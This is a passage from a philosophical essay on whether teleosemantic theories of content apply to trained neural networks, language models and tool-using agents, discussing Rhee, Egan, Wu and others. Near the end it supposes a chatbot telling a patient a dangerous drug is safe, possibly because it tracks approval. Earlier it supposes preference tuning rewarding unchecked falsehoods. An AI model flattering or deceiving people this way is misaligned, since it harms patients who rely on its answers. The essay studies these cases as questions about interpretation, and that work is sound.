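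He doesn't think the dilemma is decisive and urges philosophers to develop candidate theories so that others can judge them. Several papers published in 2026 propose such theories or give reasons for wanting one.

### How far the biological theories have already stretched

The history of these theories gives a rough standard for how much a theory can change and remain the same theory. When Millikan and Papineau accepted trial-and-error learning as a source of functions, they stopped requiring reproduction or a population of organisms. They kept only the pattern of explaining why something is there now by what it or earlier things like it did. Philosophers still treated the result as teleosemantics.

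Shea extended the theory further, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* recommends his version for networks because it relaxes many of the older evolutionary commitments. Standard summaries now include the wider conditions. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, say that either evolution or a learning process can establish a function, and that designers' intentions might assign functions in some artificial systems. A student who first learned the theory from their survey would not think that applying it to a trained network modified it.

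A survey can include a change that nobody has justified, though, so the wording of the latest one is a poor guide to how much the theory has changed. A better test is whether the theory still explains content in the same way. It does if we only count training as a kind of learning. Basing a state's content on its users' purposes instead of its history produces a different theory, because content then no longer depends on why the state is there.

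### Does a theory with the same ingredients collapse into the old one?

Millikan and Neander both explain content by information and selection, but they disagree about whether a frog that snaps at black paper has made a mistake. A theory of networks could also use information and selection and still assign different contents than either of their theories does. If it "collapsed" into theirs, that would mean only that it belonged to the same family of theories.

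*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) offers a possible example of this. Rhee objects to the way philosophers often picture reference, as a hook between a word and a thing, because we can't inspect any such hook in another person. Instead, we judge that someone is referring to Paris because she can tell it apart from Paris, Texas, answer questions about it, accept corrections and keep to the subject. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities a referential profile. People build their profiles partly from perception and memory, whereas a language model could have only a derivative kind, inherited from text.

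On this account, the text around the word "Paris" activates one profile in the model, such as the capital of France, the home of the Louvre or the town in Texas, so the word has no fixed link to one city. Rhee suggests that many hallucinations, in which a model confidently states a falsehood, occur when the wrong profile becomes active.

Rhee also explains how training could separate the profiles. A language model gives every possible next token v a score z, and converts the scores into probabilities p. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score is

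∂L/∂z_v = p(v) − 1 for the token that actually comes next

∂L/∂z_v = p(v) for every other token

Suppose that after "The Louvre is in", a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, "Berlin" 0.3 and "Texas" 0.1. The gradients for their scores are −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so training pushes the score for "Paris" up, and pushes "Berlin" down three times as hard as "Texas". Each prediction therefore contrasts the correct word with all the alternatives, and over many contexts the model could learn from these contrasts which facts go with Paris, France and which go with Paris, Texas.

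This theory keeps the informational condition, because Rhee traces a causal chain from the city through people, their texts and the model's weights to its activations. It also relies on training to explain why the profiles last. Rhee doesn't say that training gives the profiles functions, but the theory needs something like functions to explain error. A profile includes norms about which continuations are appropriate, and these norms come from human practices of correction. The obvious explanation for why they apply to a state inside a network is that training strengthened the state because it met them.

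Rhee's theory therefore seems to become a modified teleosemantics when it has to account for mistakes. This doesn't count against the theory, because a profile may still describe what a network represents better than a list of links between words and things does. Someone who wants to know what a model's states are about also has no reason to care whether the correct theory counts as new.

### Would the methods survive a really different theory?

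The other half of the dilemma is less convincing as it stands. Geneticists disable genes to find out what the genes do, and the method doesn't assume that genes represent anything. Similarly, researchers can ablate a direction in activation space to find out what it contributes to a network's output, whichever theory of content is right.

Cognitive scientists also manage without a single theory of representation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare uses of the concept in philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science. On the most permissive concept, common in machine learning, a state represents anything it carries information about. A more demanding one requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals, in a format that later processing could use, or both. The most demanding requires the system to use the information. For example,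 the signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but extracting it takes much further processing, so whether the retina represents the object depends on the concept. Baker and colleagues think different research projects need different concepts, so they don't rank them.

The permissive concept does not allow for errors such as Joan's mistaking a fox for a cat. Baker and colleagues imagine a brain area that responds to faces and responds in the same way to an electrical outlet that looks like a face. The response to the outlet is an error only if we assume that the area's task is something like recognising other people.

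Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers can therefore train probes and compare patterns of activity before anyone has settled what fixes content. They run into difficulty when they draw conclusions about content from the results. *The Concept of Representation in ML* criticises one such conclusion, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They measured how similar each model's activations were for every pair of inputs, then compared these patterns of similarity across models. The patterns matched more closely as models became larger and more capable, even between models trained on images and models trained on text. Huh and colleagues suggested that the models were converging because they were all approximating the same underlying reality more closely.

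The paper objects that a match between two models can't determine what either of them represents. If both models responded to horses in poor light just as they respond to dogs, their activations would match well, but the comparison wouldn't reveal whether they were making the same mistake or representing something broader than dogs. Models may also converge less than it seemed. Gröger and colleagues showed in 2026 that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental similarity. When they controlled for this, many of the reported matches disappeared, although some local similarities remained.

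If a theory of networks did without information and selection, researchers could therefore still use the same methods, but the theory would need its own account of error before the results could support claims about what a network represents. Such a theory would also weaken arguments by analogy with humans. If a "belief" in a network had little in common with a human belief, a researcher who found one couldn't assume that it would guide behaviour as a human belief does.

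### Content that fits no human concept

Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the contents of a network's states are partly or wholly "alien". A network's training and the standard of success in it are very unlike anything in an animal's life, so the network might track features of the world that help it predict text or earn rewards but that people have never had a reason to pick out.

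Image classifiers provide some evidence for this. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made changes to photographs that people hardly noticed but that caused a classifier to mistake, for example, a dog for a cat. They labelled each altered picture with the classifier's wrong answer and trained a new classifier only on these pictures. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new classifier did far better than chance on ordinary photographs. The faint patterns that people overlook must therefore carry real information about cats, and classifiers can use it.

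This is good evidence that networks recognise things by means alien to us, but weaker evidence of alien content, because the states that respond to these patterns might still represent cats. Preference tuning could produce a clearer case. If raters check only some kinds of claim, training might strengthen a state that groups true claims together with false claims of the kinds raters never check. Neither "true" nor "popular" would accurately describe what that state tracks.

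Even so, alien content is a weak reason for a separate theory, because teleosemantics does not require a content to correspond to an existing word. The frog's state may not match any human concept either, and Agar's proposal for its content, *small, dark, moving frog food*, is hardly an everyday concept.

The difficulty is for researchers' methods, because they usually have to choose a probe's labels before training it, and a probe for truth will find whatever direction comes closest to truth. The Othello probes that looked for "black" and "white" instead of "mine" and "the opponent's" are a mild example. If no available label is right, a probe may still succeed often enough to hide the mismatch. The opposite risk is that anyone whose probe fails could say that the content is alien. To test this claim, researchers would have to describe when the state should be active, in however many words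 it takes, and check the description on new cases.

### A language model with notes and tools

Many current systems, which developers call agents, combine one or more language models with other components. Suppose an assistant that manages appointments consists of a language model, a file of notes and a search tool. On Monday, the model writes "dentist moved to Thursday" in the file. By Wednesday, the model's activations from Monday no longer exist, but it reads the note and tells the user to go to the dentist the next day.

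Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what bears the content in such a system. It could be the language model, the temporary state of the whole system, a planning component, or a loop of tool use that extends over time. They suggest a modular theory, in which components acquire content through different histories, functions and roles.

The modular answer helps locate mistakes. If the dentist moves the appointment again and nobody updates the file, the mistake is in the note, even though the model reads it correctly. The mistake is in the model if the note is right but the model's activations represent "Thursday" as Tuesday. A theory that assigned content only to the whole assistant would miss this difference. But the whole assistant may have content too, since it is still natural to say on Tuesday night, when the model isn't running, that the assistant has the appointment down for Thursday.

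The components can also get their content in different ways, since the words in the note have conventional meanings, while the model's activations have functions that come from training. Convention and training can also combine. If developers rewarded the model for completing long tasks, they may have strengthened its habit of writing notes that help it later. Millikan's theory could then treat the model on Monday as the note's producer and the model on Wednesday as its consumer, much like the bee that dances and the bees that follow the dance.

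None of this clearly requires a separate theory. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up a museum's address in his notebook, and argued that the notebook plays the role that memory plays for others. So the question of whether content can lie outside the brain predates these systems. Brains also contain parts with different histories, since evolution shaped a rat's eyes but learning shapes its knowledge of a particular maze.

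Conflicts between components are harder to handle. Suppose the search tool's developers trained it to return the pages people click on most, but the company that built the assistant wants accurate answers. Returning a popular page full of errors would then be a success for the tool and a failure for the assistant. An animal's parts can conflict too, but selection has mostly shaped them to work together, so theories of content have rarely needed a rule for choosing between two standards for one state. A theory of agents would need such a rule, and existing theories don't obviously supply one.

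### Is something missing from every modified theory?

Two of the 2026 papers argue that the problem is more basic and lies in what teleosemantics takes for granted. Cojocariu accepts that training is genuine selection and that a causal chain connects the world to a model's weights, but he denies that this is enough, because the selection is connected to the world only through text and raters. He concludes that teleosemantics always assumed an organism already in contact with its surroundings, and that nobody noticed the assumption because animals always satisfied it.

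Cojocariu illustrates this with settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. For the settlers, "outside" soon comes to suggest a lethal vacuum, and "heavy" changes meaning because gravity is weaker. The model keeps recommending stepping outside for fresh air until the settlers' own writing enters its training data. He concludes that the model's states vary with text about a world, not with the world itself.

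The example shows less than he claims. If someone moved frogs to a pond where all the small dark moving things were poisonous, the frogs would keep snapping at them too, and Millikan would say that the frogs misrepresented the poison as food. A state must have content to be wrong, including by being out of date. A settler's memories of the weather on Earth don't vary with conditions on Mars either, but they are still about weather. The settlers could also tell the model where it is, and its advice would probably improve.

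Cojocariu needs the further claim that a system's content must begin with its own encounters with things. He supports it by describing how children learn. A child meets dogs, then learns "dog" as a label for them, and only later uses the word in general statements such as "dogs are mammals". A language model starts with the general statements, and he argues that it can't work back to the encounters. His account of how children learn the word is plausible, but it doesn't show that a state about dogs can't be acquired in another way.

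His position also treats frogs and networks alike with respect to representation. He follows Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who hold that minds without language are in touch with the world but have no content. On that view, teleosemantics doesn't explain content in frogs either, so accepting his argument would mean replacing the theory for animals as well as networks.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how a system that represents nothing first comes to represent something. Wu argues more generally that five major approaches to the mind, including teleosemantics, assume part of the answer. Natural selection doesn't presuppose representation, but teleosemantics applies only to states that later processes already use to guide behaviour, and Wu thinks we need to explain this organisation. If we explain it using an earlier system of the same kind, we then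 have to explain that system's organisation too.

Wu acknowledges that every theory leaves something unexplained. Early geneticists could explain inheritance by genes without knowing what genes were made of. But it would be circular to explain how the first replicating thing appeared by saying that its genes replicated. Wu therefore sets two conditions on any theory of how representation begins. It must not use concepts that presuppose the system already represents things, and it must make intelligible how a system goes from not representing to representing.

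Selected-effects theories can arguably meet both conditions. For example, a mutation might make a molecule on a bacterium's surface change shape near a toxin, and this change might happen to make the bacterium tumble away. At first, the molecule affects behaviour only as any chemical might. But if the bacterium's descendants spread because tumbling took them away from the toxin, later bacteria have the molecule for that reason, and it has acquired a function. This explains how the function arose without appealing to content.

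Wu could reply that the molecule is still not a representation, because in Wu's sense a state is a representation only if later processing is sensitive to what the state is about, and not just to its statistical relations with other states. It is reasonable to want that sensitivity explained, but the disagreement is then about how demanding the concept of representation should be, and the charge of circularity no longer applies to teleosemantics.

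Wu doubts that language models have clearly made the change, and cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models did worse when a problem's logic no longer matched familiar patterns of words. Those models were much weaker than the ones in use in 2026, and Wu's main argument doesn't depend on these results. Networks make the question easier in one respect, because researchers can study how they change during training. A network starts with random weights, which produce activations that affect its outputs for no particular reason. Researchers can use copies of the model saved during training to look for when a state starts to carry information and when the network starts to use it.

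### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan's view would make most of the modifications unnecessary. In "How to Think about Mental Content" (2014), she argues, as Wu summarises it, that content is something theorists posit and not an intrinsic property of mental states. On her account, a computational theory specifies which mathematical function a mechanism computes. When researchers add that the mechanism's states are about edges or flies, they give a gloss, which explains how computing that function helps the creature do something we are interested in, such as seeing.

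Suppose a small network adds two whole numbers from 1 to 12 and subtracts 12 if the total is more than 12. Given 11 and 5, it returns 4. People who use it for calendars can say it represents April as five months after November, and people who use it for clocks can say it represents 4 o'clock as five hours after 11. The network computes the same thing in both cases, and on Egan's view neither description is uniquely correct. To give either description, we don't need to know how the network was trained or whether it has ever been in contact with a calendar.

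This approach suits networks at least as well as brains. Neuroscientists have to work out which function a brain area computes, whereas a network's weights specify its arithmetic exactly, even if a simpler description is hard to find. Wu objects that even if content is a matter of interpretation, something must make a system eligible to be interpreted in this way. Egan can fairly reply that a system is eligible because it computes a function and doing so contributes to some capacity in its usual surroundings.

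A teleosemanticist can't adopt this view just for networks, though, because the reasons for it apply equally to frogs. On this view, whether a frog makes a mistake when it snaps at black paper depends on what a biologist wants to explain. Egan avoids modifying the theory of content for networks by giving up the idea that a state can be wrong by the system's own standard, even for animals.

This is a drawback for a researcher who wants to know what a model really represents. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that a dangerous drug is safe, and investigators find an internal state that led to the answer. The developer says the state represented the drug as safe, so the chatbot was mistaken. A critic says it represented the answer as one that people would approve of, so the chatbot was telling the patient what she wanted to hear. If the two descriptions predict different results from editing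 the state, an experiment can rule one out. But if both fit everything the network computes, then on Egan's view there is no further fact about which is correct, and the choice depends on what the investigators want to explain.

On a teleosemantic theory, there may be a further fact about what training kept the state for, though the investigators may be unable to discover it. A deflationist can reply that they are free to study the training history anyway, and that calling the result "content" doesn't help them predict anything. This is a good reply for an engineer who only wants to stop the chatbot from giving dangerous advice, but much less satisfying for someone who must decide whether the chatbot deceived the patient. She wanted the state's content to settle that question, and on Egan's view the content depends partly on why she is asking.
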